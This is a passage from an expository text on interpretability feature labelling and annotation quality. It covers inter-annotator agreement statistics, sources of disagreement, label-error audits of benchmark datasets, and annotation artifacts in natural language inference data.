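1. **Open annotation.** An annotator describes every feature in free text.
2. **Label organisation.** Someone merges labels that mean the same thing, splits labels that cover different things, and adds any that are missing.
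3. **Closed annotation.** The annotator goes through the features again and chooses from the new list, with as many labels per feature as necessary.

The last two stages can then be repeated. Because all the features are revisited, a category that emerges late can still apply to the first feature. This is an important difference from the growing list in the BERT study, where early labels influenced later ones. Allowing several labels per feature also helps with polysemantic features. In CaffeNet, two features both responded to fur, but one also responded to rubber tyres and the other to fine cell patterns. With only one label each, both might have been called "fur".

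The researchers tested the labels with 12,800 judgements from Mechanical Turk workers. For each image, workers saw the labels of up to three features that had contributed to the network's answer. On average, 75% agreed that the labels were relevant to the image, and 70% agreed that they fitted the class the network had chosen. The study did not test the original free-text labels, so these figures don't show that the three stages improved them. Labels such as "animals, furs or brown" are also easy to agree with, since an image has to fit only one part.

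One failure shows why the list needs revision. The network correctly recognised a cassette player, partly through features labelled "rubber tires" and "rounded". Kuwajima and colleagues suspect that these features were responding to the player's two round speakers, a connection that workers could easily miss. "Rubber tires" may have reasonably described the images the annotator saw, but a broader label such as "dark round objects" might have covered the speakers as well. Tidying the wording would not have revealed this problem, because someone had to see the label fail on a new image to notice it.

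For most projects, writing free-text labels first and then merging them into a fixed list works better than using either form alone. The list makes it possible to count features by type, and the free-text stage allows unexpected concepts to be included in it. This requires at least one extra pass through the features, which is hard to justify if the aim is to understand only a few of them. It also helps to keep the original descriptions next to the final labels. If "splashes of water" becomes "water" during merging, a later researcher with a different question may need to split it again.

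## What does disagreement between annotators show?

Anyone who merges free-text labels into a fixed list has to decide which differences between the labels matter. Three people who describe one feature in three ways may have seen the same pattern, seen different patterns, or barely looked. A single agreement figure doesn't show which of these happened, and even simple figures are easy to misread.

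### Correcting agreement for chance

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same answer. It can be high by accident. If two people each say "yes" to a random 90% of items, they will match on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of them. Kappa, the statistic used in several studies described earlier, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement that chance would produce.

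In Dalvi and colleagues' study of word clusters in BERT, three annotators judged whether each cluster was meaningful. Their answers matched the final ones for about 92% of clusters on average, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.61. Kappa was this low because the final answer was "yes" for 87% of clusters. Two people who each said "yes" at random 87% of the time would agree on 0.87² + 0.13², or about 78%, of clusters. With unrounded figures, kappa comes to (0.917 − 0.775) ÷ (1 − 0.775), or 0.63. The published value is slightly lower, which suggests that the annotators said "yes" a little more than 87% of the time.

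An annotator who said "yes" to every cluster would have matched 87% of the final answers, with a kappa of 0. If the final answers had been evenly split, agreement of 92% would have meant a kappa of about 0.83. Kappa values from tasks with different mixes of answers are therefore hard to compare. The same annotators also judged whether neighbouring clusters could form a meaningful group. Their raw agreement with the final answers was lower on this question (82%), but kappa was slightly higher (0.64) because chance agreement was lower.

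There are two further problems with reading 0.61 as the reliability of the BERT labels. First, it measures each annotator's agreement with the final answer, which came from resolving disagreements among the same three people. Each annotator differed from the final answer on about 8% of clusters. If that answer was the majority's, about 25% of clusters had one dissenter. Two of the three pairs disagree in a two-to-one split, so two annotators would have disagreed with each other on about 17% of clusters, which gives 83% agreement and a kappa of only about 0.2. If the researchers settled disputes in another way, such as by discussion, the annotators may have agreed with each other more often.

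Dalvi and colleagues report how often annotators agreed that a cluster was meaningful, but not how often they agreed on its name. Three annotators could all say "yes" to a cluster of German towns, then name it "Germany", "places" and "proper nouns". The paper's conclusions about what BERT has learned depend on these names.

### Measuring agreement on free text

Kappa only works for answers that either match or don't, so it doesn't suit free text. Researchers can instead score how similar two descriptions are. BERTScore, the measure used earlier to compare MILAN's labels with people's, uses a language model to represent each word in its context as a list of numbers. It then matches each word in one description with the most similar word in the other and averages the similarities. It does the same starting from the other description, then combines the two averages.

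In MILANNOTATIONS, average agreement between annotators, measured by BERTScore, ranged from 0.17 to 0.27 across the seven networks. These scores are not on the same scale as kappa. Even unrelated English sentences usually get a high raw BERTScore, so the published figures have presumably been rescaled to put unrelated sentences near 0. That rescaling doesn't account for words such as "objects" that recur throughout this dataset. A better baseline would be the average similarity between descriptions of different units in the same network.

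Similar wording is also a poor guide to whether two people saw the same pattern. Each pair of descriptions below is for one unit and comes from *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*.

| Two people's descriptions | Wording | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "objects that are in pairs" and "two of the same object next to each other" | Mostly different | Nearly the same |
| "red objects" and "bright red and yellow objects" | Mostly shared | Different predictions for yellow objects |
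| "brown snakes" and "long, thin objects" | Different | One is much narrower |
| "plaid shirts and trees" and "stripes and plaid shirts" | Mostly shared | Different predictions for trees |

BERTScore has no information about the feature, so it can't tell whether the difference between "red" and "red and yellow" matters for predicting activations.

The paper suggests that agreement varied between networks because some have clearer top-activating images. Word choice could also contribute. The ResNet trained on the Places images had the lowest agreement, and people used 633 different words to describe 256 units in one of its layers. The AlexNet trained on the same images had the highest agreement, and people used 297 and 486 different words for two layers of the same size. The ResNet units may be less clear, or they may respond to more varied things that people can name in more ways.

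Comparing the predictions people make from each description would be more useful. Researchers could give each description to a new group of people, ask which of 50 new images fit it, and calculate kappa between the two sets of choices. "Objects that are in pairs" and "two of the same object next to each other" should lead to similar choices, but "brown snakes" and "long, thin objects" should not. This requires more annotation, but researchers could do it for a sample of units.

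### Agreement depends on the question

Two annotators can agree well on one question about a feature and much less on another, as did the two researchers who independently rated 40 features for *From Input to Output*. Each machine-written interpretation described what activates the feature, which words it makes more likely, and how the two are connected. In one illustration, text about cats activates a feature that promotes "cute" and "lovely".

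The researchers rated how plausible the connection was from 1 to 5 and counted 4 or above as a pass. They also classified the connection as "equivalent" (the same concept on both sides), "shift" (different but related concepts) or "break" (no clear connection).

| Question | Same answer | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Is the connection plausible enough to pass? | 37 of 40 | 0.83 |
| Is it equivalent, a shift or a break? | 28 of 40 | 0.58 |

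Some of the disagreement may come from an unclear boundary between "equivalent" and "shift". One feature responds to construction materials and promotes "mortar" and "limestone", and the paper classifies it as equivalent. Another responds to tourism and promotes "Malibu" and "Kauai", and the paper classifies it as a shift. Both go from a general topic to specific examples, so a careful reader could put them in the same category.

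Two experts agreed on the category only 70% of the time, so one of the paper's main findings, that 71% of 215 well-described features are not equivalent, could change considerably with a different boundary. A language model helped classify those 215 features, and the researchers reviewed the results. The agreement rate is based on only 40 features, and its 95% confidence interval is roughly 55% to 82%.

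The high agreement on plausibility also doesn't show that the two researchers would have written similar labels themselves, because both were judging the same finished interpretation. The sampling may have raised agreement too, since it deliberately included features with low, middle and high automated scores, and clear failures and successes are easier to agree on than borderline cases.

### Four sources of disagreement

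When two annotators label the same feature differently, the simplest explanation is carelessness. For example, an annotator might type "red objects" after glancing at a few images, but would write something else after looking again.

Careful annotators can disagree because unclear instructions lead them to do different tasks. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) measured this effect by randomly assigning 60 people to three groups and asking them all to judge whether the same 200 Twitter posts were hateful.

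| Instructions | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal view | 74% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 73% | 0.15 |
| Apply the definition with detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |

The short definition made almost no difference. People who received it tended to disagree about the same posts as people who gave their personal views, which suggests they relied on their own opinions. Feature labelling is a different task, but a one-sentence instruction to describe what images have in common leaves at least as much room for interpretation.

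Annotators can also choose different levels of generality. "Brown snakes" and "long, thin objects" can both describe every image shown. Researchers could make the instructions clearer by requesting the narrowest description that covers all the examples, though that description may still be too narrow for the feature.

Finally, the feature itself may be mixed. If a unit responds to plaid shirts and to trees for unrelated reasons, one person may name the shirts and another the trees, and both will be partly right. A third person described the unit with the snakes as "chains, poles and animals". We can't tell from the label alone whether this is an accurate list of unrelated things or an attempt to describe long, thin objects without noticing what they share.

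### How to tell the sources apart

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow from survey research to separate similar causes statistically. In their model, the answer that annotator i gives for item j on occasion t depends on five things:

- μⱼ, the answer that people broadly share for the item
- δᵢⱼ, the annotator's own stable reading of the item
- βⱼ, the difficulty or ambiguity of the item
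- ρᵢ, the annotator's general habits, such as being strict
- σᵢⱼₜ, temporary lapses caused by tiredness or distraction

Annotators can disagree about a feature because one of them was careless or tends to write broad labels, or because the feature responds to a mix of things. Vague instructions also leave more room for annotators to reach different interpretations after careful thought. If each person labels each feature only once, these considered differences can't be told apart from careless mistakes, because both appear as one unusual answer.

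Chew and colleagues tested the model on data in which four people labelled 500 pairs of sentences. The annotators decided whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither, and explained their answers. Two months later, they reviewed everyone's answers and explanations without knowing who had written them.

A typical annotator rejected about 7% of their own earlier answers, and this rate varied much more between annotators than between sentence pairs. On pairs that the researchers classed as ambiguous, annotators disagreed with the consensus more often but rejected their own answers less often. This pattern fits stable differences in interpretation better than carelessness, but the evidence is weakened because the researchers identified the ambiguous pairs from the annotations themselves.

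Chew and colleagues conclude that disagreement in this data mostly reflects stable differences between people, but their figures also allow a more cautious reading. Whether people accepted an answer varied most with how strict the reviewer was, followed closely by the sentence pair. Particular combinations of writer and reviewer, the most direct sign of shared or conflicting interpretations, accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in the model. Some of that tenth may come from annotators favouring their own answers, which they also reviewed. All these estimates are rough because there were only four annotators.

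The repeated judgements are still a good idea to borrow. A study of features could combine them with three other checks:

1. The same annotators label some features again after several weeks, without seeing their first answers.
2. A random half of the annotators receive revised instructions that specify how general a label should be.
3. Annotators can give several labels for each feature.
4. Researchers test the competing labels on fresh examples chosen to separate them.

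The table shows what each check would probably find.

| Source | Repeat labels | Revised instructions | Several labels allowed | Fresh examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | The person often changes their answer | Little effect | Little effect | The careless label usually fails |
| Unclear instructions | The person usually repeats their answer | Disagreement falls | Some differences disappear | Several labels may pass |
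| Different generality | The person usually repeats their answer | Disagreement falls | People may list both levels | One level predicts activations better |
| Mixed feature | The person repeats the answer or switches between meanings | Little effect | Different people's lists overlap | Each meaning activates the feature |

No single check is enough. A person who habitually skims may give the same poor label twice, and someone who remembers their first answer will look more consistent than they are.

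For the unit with plaid shirts and trees, researchers could test a plaid blanket, a bare tree and a wire fence. If the blanket and the tree activate it but the fence doesn't, the unit may well be mixed. If all three activate it, a better label might be "crossing lines", which none of the three annotators wrote. New examples can show that the annotators were all describing the same pattern at the wrong level of generality.

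### Should researchers merge the answers?

Most machine learning datasets have a single correct label for each item. When annotators disagree, researchers take a majority vote, weight the annotators by reliability, ask someone to adjudicate, or discard the item. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) calls this resolving variation and contrasts it with embracing variation, which means keeping and using the different answers.

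Plank uses the term "human label variation" only for plausible differences, which arise because the item is ambiguous, the annotators have different perspectives, or more than one answer is correct. Plank treats slips of attention as errors, and acknowledges that it is still difficult to tell errors from variation. In *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), Aroyo and Welty made an influential early case for keeping variation. They rejected the assumption that every item has one true answer, and proposed using a crowd's answers to capture a range of reasonable interpretations.

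The argument for merging annotators' labels is strongest when the question has a factual answer. Whether a post is hateful may depend partly on who is reading it, but researchers can test whether a feature responds to Korean text by running Korean text through the network and recording the activation. An annotator who sincerely predicts the wrong result is still wrong. However, several descriptions of a feature are often true, and which is most useful depends partly on what the description is for.

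*What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues, 2026), a study of concepts in language models, illustrates a different drawback of discarding contested items. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that detect a concept from a model's internal activity. A language model labelled the training texts, and the researchers checked that model against human judgements. Four people decided whether each of 397 short texts implied ambition and whether each of 500 others implied envy, and they could flag a text as "borderline". Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.75 for both concepts.

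The researchers kept a text only if one uncertain annotator changing their mind couldn't alter the result. They kept texts with a three-to-one vote if nobody had flagged uncertainty or only the dissenter had, and texts with a unanimous vote if at most one annotator had. This left 360 texts for ambition and 471 for envy. The language model's labels were 98% accurate on the ambition texts and 93% accurate on the envy texts.

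These rules make sense for checking whether the model handles clear cases, but they also remove the texts on which it was most likely to fail. If it had answered correctly on half of the discarded texts, its accuracy on the full sets would have been about 94% and 90%, though some of those texts may have no correct answer.

Flags are useful because a split between confident annotators suggests that they are applying different definitions, while a split between unsure annotators suggests that the text is ambiguous. Abdelwahab and colleagues did use disagreement at an earlier stage, when they were defining each concept. They independently labelled sample texts, looked for criteria they had been applying without writing them down, and added those criteria to the definition. They usually repeated this process two or three times.

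### What merging does to a polysemantic feature

Suppose a feature responds equally often to academic citations and Korean text. Of five annotators, three write "academic citations", one writes "Korean text", and one writes both. A majority vote produces "academic citations", which has a recall of only 0.5, and makes the feature look as if it has one meaning. If researchers instead discard features with low agreement, they may lose this one. Over thousands of features, either rule would make a network look easier to understand than it is.

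An adjudicator who reads all five answers and checks the examples could write "academic citations and Korean text". Merging answers doesn't have to lose information if the final label can have several parts. Voting loses information here because it keeps only one of two correct partial answers.

Keeping all five answers preserves the mentions of Korean text, but the proportions are misleading. Four of the five people mentioned citations and two mentioned Korean, although the feature responds to both equally often. Citations may just have been more noticeable or appeared first on the page. Keeping every answer also preserves mistakes. If four people label another feature "headlights" and a careless fifth writes "red objects", a program that looks for dissimilar labels could wrongly classify the feature as polysemantic.

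Röttger and colleagues argue that researchers should decide before annotation starts which kind of data they want. In the descriptive approach, annotators give their own views, and disagreement reflects the range of views as well as any errors. In the prescriptive approach, annotators apply a written standard, and disagreement means that someone misapplied it or that it needs revision. Röttger and colleagues warn that a dataset will have no clear use if its creators don't deliberately choose one of these approaches.

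For a polysemantic feature, descriptive instructions might ask, "What do you notice in these examples?" The answers could suggest meanings the researchers had not considered, but low agreement would be expected and would be weak evidence about the quality of the annotations. Prescriptive instructions might require a separate label for every pattern that appears in at least three examples. An annotator who reported only the citations would then have made an identifiable mistake, and agreement on the number of patterns would be worth measuring. MILANNOTATIONS falls between the two. Its instructions don't specify when to list different things separately, so when one worker writes "plaid shirts and trees" and another "stripes and plaid shirts", neither has broken a rule.

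## How are wrong labels found, and do they change conclusions?

A label is wrong only if it breaks the dataset's standard. The instructions for MILANNOTATIONS leave that standard unclear, but ordinary datasets of images and questions usually have a clear one. For example, an image labelled "tiger" should show a tiger. Researchers have audited many of these datasets for wrong labels, and parts of their method also apply to feature labels.

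### How confident learning flags suspect labels

Checking every label is expensive, so many audits start with a program that picks out the suspicious ones. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a method called confident learning on ten popular datasets of images, text and audio. It has four steps:

1. A model that has not trained on the labels under review estimates the probability of every class for each item.
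2. The program estimates how many items with one label really belong to another class. For example, it counts an item labelled "tiger" as a probable cheetah if the model's probability for "cheetah" is at least as high as its average for items labelled "cheetah".
3. It adds up these mismatches to estimate the total number of wrong labels.
4. It subtracts the probability of the most likely other class from the probability of the given label, and flags that number of items with the lowest results.

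If the model gives a picture labelled "tiger" a 5% chance of being a tiger and a 90% chance of being a cheetah, the result is −0.85, and the program will probably flag it.

The program flagged 5,440 of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers commonly use as a test set. Five workers on Mechanical Turk then judged each flagged image independently. They saw examples of the labeled class and of the class the model suggested, and said whether the image showed the first, the second, both or neither. The original label stood only if at least three workers chose it. The label failed this test for 2,916 images, or 5.8% of the validation set.

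| Category | Majority answer | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Correctable | The suggested label | 1,428 |
| Multi-label | Both labels | 597 |
| Neither | Neither label | 293 |
| Non-agreement | No majority | 598 |

Northcutt and colleagues define errors broadly, counting all four categories. A multi-label image has a true but incomplete label, and non-agreement may only mean that the image is ambiguous. The original label is clearly wrong for 1,721 images, or 3.4%.

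By the broad definition, the error rate averaged at least 3.3% across the ten datasets. It ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10% for QuickDraw, a set of sketches. On average, workers confirmed 51% of the flagged items they checked.

Correcting the labels barely changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models, but it greatly changed their ranking on the 1,428 correctable images. On these images, the large model NASNet fell from first to 29th, while the small model ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The researchers suggest that larger models are better at learning the annotators' habitual mistakes.

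The selection of images may also have contributed. An image could enter this group only if a ResNet-50 model predicted a different label and workers then preferred that prediction. This favours ResNet-50 and perhaps its smaller relative, ResNet-18.

The correctable images make up 2.9% of the test set once images without a clear answer are removed. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 if this share rose to about 9%. Their warning about unstable rankings therefore applies mainly to datasets with more label errors than ImageNet.

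### Audits from 2025 and 2026

Later audits found higher error rates, and some found large changes in rankings. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had seven trained annotators relabel ImageNet's whole validation set. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) used the new labels to check ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that an earlier model could not classify.

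*RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) rechecked POPE, a test of whether models can tell if a given object is in an image. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2026) audited BIRD Mini-Dev and Spider 2.0-Snow, two tests of how well models turn questions into database queries.

| Audit | Dataset | Wrong labels | Rankings after correction |
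|---|---|---|---|
| Volkov and colleagues | ImageNet validation set | About 12% | Of ten models, the top two and bottom three kept their places, and the others moved by one or two |
| Guo | ImageNet-Hard, images from ImageNet | 32% | Top-ten models moved by up to two places |
| Neuhaus and Hein | POPE | 9.3% of "yes" answers, 1.7% of "no" answers | Of 17 models, the first fell to 10th and the 12th rose to 2nd |
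| Jin, Choi and colleagues | BIRD Mini-Dev and Spider 2.0-Snow | 52.8% and 62.8% | On a corrected sample from BIRD, 16 systems moved by up to nine places |

The changes in the last row are the largest, but the corrected sample had only 100 questions, so each question was worth one percentage point. One system rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first. A few questions can't explain a gain that large, but many of the smaller changes could be different in another sample.

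The ImageNet result shows that wrong labels can favour one type of model. Correcting the labels raised the accuracy of general-purpose multimodal language models by 5 to 6 points, but that of models trained on ImageNet labels by at most 1.2, presumably because those models had learned some of the dataset's mistakes. Part of the gain comes from more lenient scoring, since a prediction now counts as correct if it matches any object listed for the image.

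### Why audits miss errors

An audit that checks only flagged items gives a lower bound on the error rate, because some unflagged labels are wrong too. Northcutt and colleagues tested this by asking experts to review about one flagged and one unflagged image from each ImageNet class. The experts found problems with 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the unflagged ones. Because 89% of all images were unflagged, the 16% rate adds about 14 percentage points to the original 6%, for a total of around 20%.

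More than half of the problems in the unflagged images were extra objects that the label did not mention. Counting only images that do not contain the originally labelled object gives a total of roughly 10%, close to the 12% that Volkov and colleagues found by relabelling everything.

Flagging works poorly when annotators make the same mistake often enough for a model to learn it. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) describes such a case in a collection of 400,000 scanned documents. Seven undergraduates spent about two years checking every label and found that 10.5% were wrong. In the "letter" category, 31% were wrong, and 84% of the wrongly labelled documents that they could reassign were memos. A model trained on these labels learns to confidently label such memos as letters.

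*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to detect wrong labels using models that had fitted at least 99% of them. Standard warning signs, such as how badly the model predicts the label, ranked a wrong label as more suspicious than a right one about 75% of the time, where 50% is chance. A method based on how each example would change the network's weights did so about 95% of the time.

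Even a good detector doesn't show how many errors remain among the items it didn't flag. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected set of questions about long documents, fixed only questions that one system had answered confidently and got wrong. The paper acknowledges that the overall error rate is still unknown and that measuring it would take a uniform random audit. Such an audit can take much less work than a full review. For the RVL-CDIP training set, an earlier sample of 16,000 documents put the error rate at 9.8%, close to the 10.45% found by the full review.

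The checkers also make mistakes. On the same flagged ImageNet images, workers accepted the model's suggestion more often than experts did (25% against 18%) and chose "neither" less often (6% against 11%). Workers spent about five seconds on each image, compared with 67 for the experts, and may not have known a better name than the two they were shown.

Even careful relabelling projects disagree about which labels are wrong. Guo compared the labels from Volkov and colleagues with those from ReaL, a 2020 project. The original ImageNet label is wrong for 11.1% of images according to the Volkov labels and 15.7% according to ReaL. The two sets agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of images, but chance alone would produce about 77% agreement, so kappa is only about 0.4. Both sets mark the original label as wrong for only about 6% of images.

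Some recent audits use language models to check labels. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected the answers of 114 models to seven benchmarks and flagged questions on which stronger models were less likely than weaker ones to give the official answer. A language model judged 81% of the flagged questions to be mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. However, the judge may share misconceptions with the stronger models.

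### When errors reverse a comparison

Random errors make two methods look more alike without changing which scores higher. Suppose two methods label the same 1,000 features. Method A gets 70% right and tends to produce specific labels, such as "ibex". Method B gets 60% right and tends to produce broad ones, such as "animal".

If people judge the labels and make random mistakes at rate η, the share p of correct labels will appear to be

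η + (1 − 2η)p

With η = 0.2, method A scores 62% and method B scores 56%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 6, but A stays ahead, as it would for any error rate below 50%.

Now suppose the judges' only mistakes favour broad labels. They all reject a quarter of A's correct labels because they don't know the specific terms, and they all accept a quarter of B's wrong labels because a broad word seems close enough. A's score falls to 52.5% (0.75 × 70%), and B's rises to 70% (60% + 0.25 × 40%).

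| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that are right | 70% | 60% |
| Score with 20% random errors | 62% | 56% |
| Score with errors that favour broad labels | 52.5% | 70% |

In the first case, a majority vote among three judges per label would cut the random error rate from 20% to about 10%, and the gap would grow back to about 8 points. In the second case, all the judges make the same mistakes, so voting would not correct them, and collecting more labels would only make researchers more confident in the wrong ranking.

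Random errors still make differences harder to detect. *Beyond Top Activations* estimates crowd workers' error rate at 13% in one version and 23% in the other. Random errors at those rates would shrink a measured difference by 26% and 46%, respectively. At the higher rate, researchers would need about three and a half times as many judgements to detect the same difference as they would without errors.

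Many more of POPE's "yes" labels than its "no" labels were wrong, so models that readily answered "yes" scored higher than they should have. The model that fell from 1st to 10th had answered "yes" to 54% of the original questions, while the one that rose from 12th to 2nd had done so for 44%. Neuhaus and Hein also removed ambiguous questions, more of them labeled "yes" than "no", so the ranking changes aren't due to corrected errors alone.

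### Errors in concept marks

Researchers can audit concept marks by checking them against the images, since an image either contains a lamp where someone marked one or doesn't. Any errors in the marks affect every feature label that a program computes from them.

In the Network Dissection example described earlier, a unit's active regions covered 6,000 pixels and the lamp marks covered 10,000, with 1,000 in common. The score was 0.067, above the cutoff of 0.04. If annotators had missed half the lamps at random, the marks would cover 5,000 pixels and overlap the active regions by about 500. The score would fall to 500 ÷ 10,500, or 0.048, and the unit would keep its label.

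Suppose instead that the same number of marks are missing, but that the annotators mostly overlooked small lamps and the unit responds mainly to these. The marks might again cover 5,000 pixels, but with an overlap of only 100. The score would then be 100 ÷ 10,900, or 0.009, and the unit would no longer count as a lamp detector.

Some evidence suggests that Broden, the dataset behind Network Dissection, contains errors. In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) used a version that other researchers had cut into separate image crops. After getting inconsistent results, they inspected the concepts that a vision model recognised least well. They judged 27 of the 170 concepts to be mislabelled, including "eye", "mouth", "faucet" and "clock", and stopped using them. This informal check gives no error rate for individual images. Some of the errors may have arisen during cropping, so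 the result is weak evidence about the original pixel marks.

Processing labels can turn one kind of error into another. The CUB dataset contains 11,788 bird photographs, each labeled for 312 visual attributes by a single annotator. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) explains that a common version keeps 112 attributes and gives every image of a species the majority label for that species.

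The vote removes many isolated errors. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the example of an annotator recording red wings as brown because of the lighting. But if a species has red males and brown females, and most of its photographs show males, the vote will mark every female as red. A feature that correctly responds to red birds will then appear to miss many of them.

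### Testing descriptions by prediction

Descriptions of features are harder to audit because no neuron comes with a known correct description, and a second person's description can't settle whether the first is right. Comparing the wording of descriptions doesn't solve this. Bai and colleagues found that labelling every neuron "depictions" matched MILANNOTATIONS better than any labelling method did.

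The alternative is to test whether people can use the label to predict which new inputs activate the feature. Researchers could audit MILANNOTATIONS this way in four steps:

1. Draw 200 of its roughly 60,000 labels at random.
2. For each label, ask people whether it fits the 15 images that the original worker saw.
3. Ask people who can't see the activations which of a set of new images fit the label. The set should cover the whole activation range and include near misses.
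4. Compare their answers with the unit's activations, correcting for how the images were chosen.

The second step separates two kinds of failure. If a label doesn't fit the original images, the worker made a mistake. If it fits them but fails on new images, the worker may have done the job well but seen too narrow a range of examples.

A sample of 200 would give the share of labels that fail a chosen test to within about 7 percentage points. At the prices in *Beyond Top Activations*, the third step would cost around $430. The audit should report the full range of scores as well as a pass rate, because the pass rate depends on the cutoff chosen and noisy ratings can make a good label score badly.

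Nobody appears to have published a full audit of a human-labelled feature dataset. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, which introduced MILANNOTATIONS, warns that the dataset's human annotations may be noisy. The dataset's error rate is unknown, and the rates for ImageNet and other datasets can't be assumed to apply to it.

In Guo's results, 61% of the ImageNet images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images. Similarly, if researchers call features "hard to explain" because every labelling method disagrees with the human label, most of those features may simply have bad human labels. This is an inference from image classification, and no study has tested it on features.

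### How noisy images change labels

In *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) added small random changes to the pixels of the probing images, without changing the network or the human annotations. They then reran two labelling programs, Network Dissection and MILAN, and counted how many units received a different label.

The table gives the results for the last convolutional layer of VGG16, an image network trained to recognise scenes. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and people can hardly see either level of noise.

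| Standard deviation of the noise | Network Dissection labels changed | MILAN descriptions changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 6% | 29% |
| 0.05 | 18% | 42% |

The two columns are not directly comparable because the programs used different image collections and different rules for what counted as a change. For Network Dissection, any different term counted. For MILAN's free text, the researchers judged 500 pairs of descriptions by hand and chose a BERTScore cutoff of 0.642, at which the two types of misclassification were equally common. By this rule, "plants" and "green grass" count as different descriptions.

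Deliberate changes to the images had a much larger effect. By altering fewer than 10% of the images, and no pixel by more than 4/255, the researchers changed the Network Dissection labels of over 90% of the units they tested in the last two groups of VGG16 layers. One unit's label changed from "bus" to "bed". Labels for colours and textures were harder to change than labels for objects.

These figures are not label error rates. The noise changes a unit's activations, which changes the images or regions that count as its strongest responses. The program therefore bases its label on different evidence. The labels with and without noise may both be partly right, especially if the unit responds to several things. The study also didn't measure how often labels change with a new sample of clean images, which would show how much of the instability is due to the noise.

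The results may not apply to human annotators either, because programs produced the labels. To find out, researchers could show one group of people a unit's top images from the clean collection and another group its top images from the noisy one. Both groups would see the clean version of every picture. If they disagreed more than two groups shown the same images would, the extra disagreement would come from the change in examples.

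## Can a label score well without describing the feature?

An audit can find wrong labels, but it can't show whether a good overall score depends at all on the labels describing their features. Researchers found a similar problem in language datasets in 2018, when a simple program answered two thirds of a popular test correctly while reading only half of each question.

### Passing a test by reading half of it

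The test was SNLI, a dataset for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Crowd workers read an image caption, called the premise, and wrote three sentences, called hypotheses. One had to be definitely true given the premise (entailment), one possibly true (neutral) and one definitely false (contradiction).

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a basic text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The hypothesis alone doesn't determine the answer, since "There are animals outdoors" follows from some captions and contradicts others. Yet the classifier was right 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common answer. On MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied text, it scored 53.9%, compared with a baseline of 35.4%.

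The clues came from workers' shortcuts. Many wrote contradictions with words such as "nobody" and "never", or with "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity. They often made neutral sentences by adding a purpose, and entailed ones by replacing "dog" with "animal". These are annotation artifacts, patterns in labelled data that come from how people made the labels rather than from the thing labelled.

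Some of the words that signal a label in SNLI may come from the dataset's instructions. The sample premise in the guidelines was about two dogs running through a field, and the sample entailment was "There are animals outdoors". "Animal" and "outdoors" were both among the five words that most strongly signalled entailment.

Artifacts also made models look better than they were. The best of three specialised models scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, but 93.4% on the items that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and 72.7% on the others. The 72.7% may understate the model's ability, because this group includes items whose wording suggests the wrong answer, and probably a larger share of mislabelled ones.

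Artifacts are hard to remove afterwards because the fault lies in the mix of items. Gururangan and colleagues point out that artifacts don't make any single item wrong, since a dog really is an animal. Deleting the easy items can also create new clues. If researchers removed every contradiction containing "no", the word would then indicate one of the other two answers.

*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) found that "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" were still the main clues to contradiction in SNLI. The paper's training method gives less weight to items a model can solve from the hypothesis alone, but leaving the method out lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. A small effect is unsurprising because SNLI's test items contain the same artifacts, so models can score well by using them.

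Replacing the workers with language models doesn't solve the problem either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers also did well on items written by language models. Classifiers trained on one language model's items did much better on other language models' items than on SNLI, which suggests that the models' items contain similar patterns.

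### Models that recognise the annotator

Individual workers can also have their own habits. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) tested this in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* on three datasets in which a few workers had written most of the items. They ran three experiments with the language model BERT.

The researchers first added the writer's ID to each item. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA (a set of science questions), from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI. The CommonsenseQA gain could be due to chance. They then trained BERT to identify the five most productive writers from the text alone. BERT did this well on CommonsenseQA, with F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.91, but scored below 0.5 on MultiNLI, which had 380 writers.

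Finally, they tested BERT on examples from writers who were absent from the training data. For five groups of OpenBookQA writers, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on random test sets of the same size. The smallest of these groups had written only about 44 questions, so the individual figures are rough, but accuracy was lower for all five. Results on the other two datasets were mixed.

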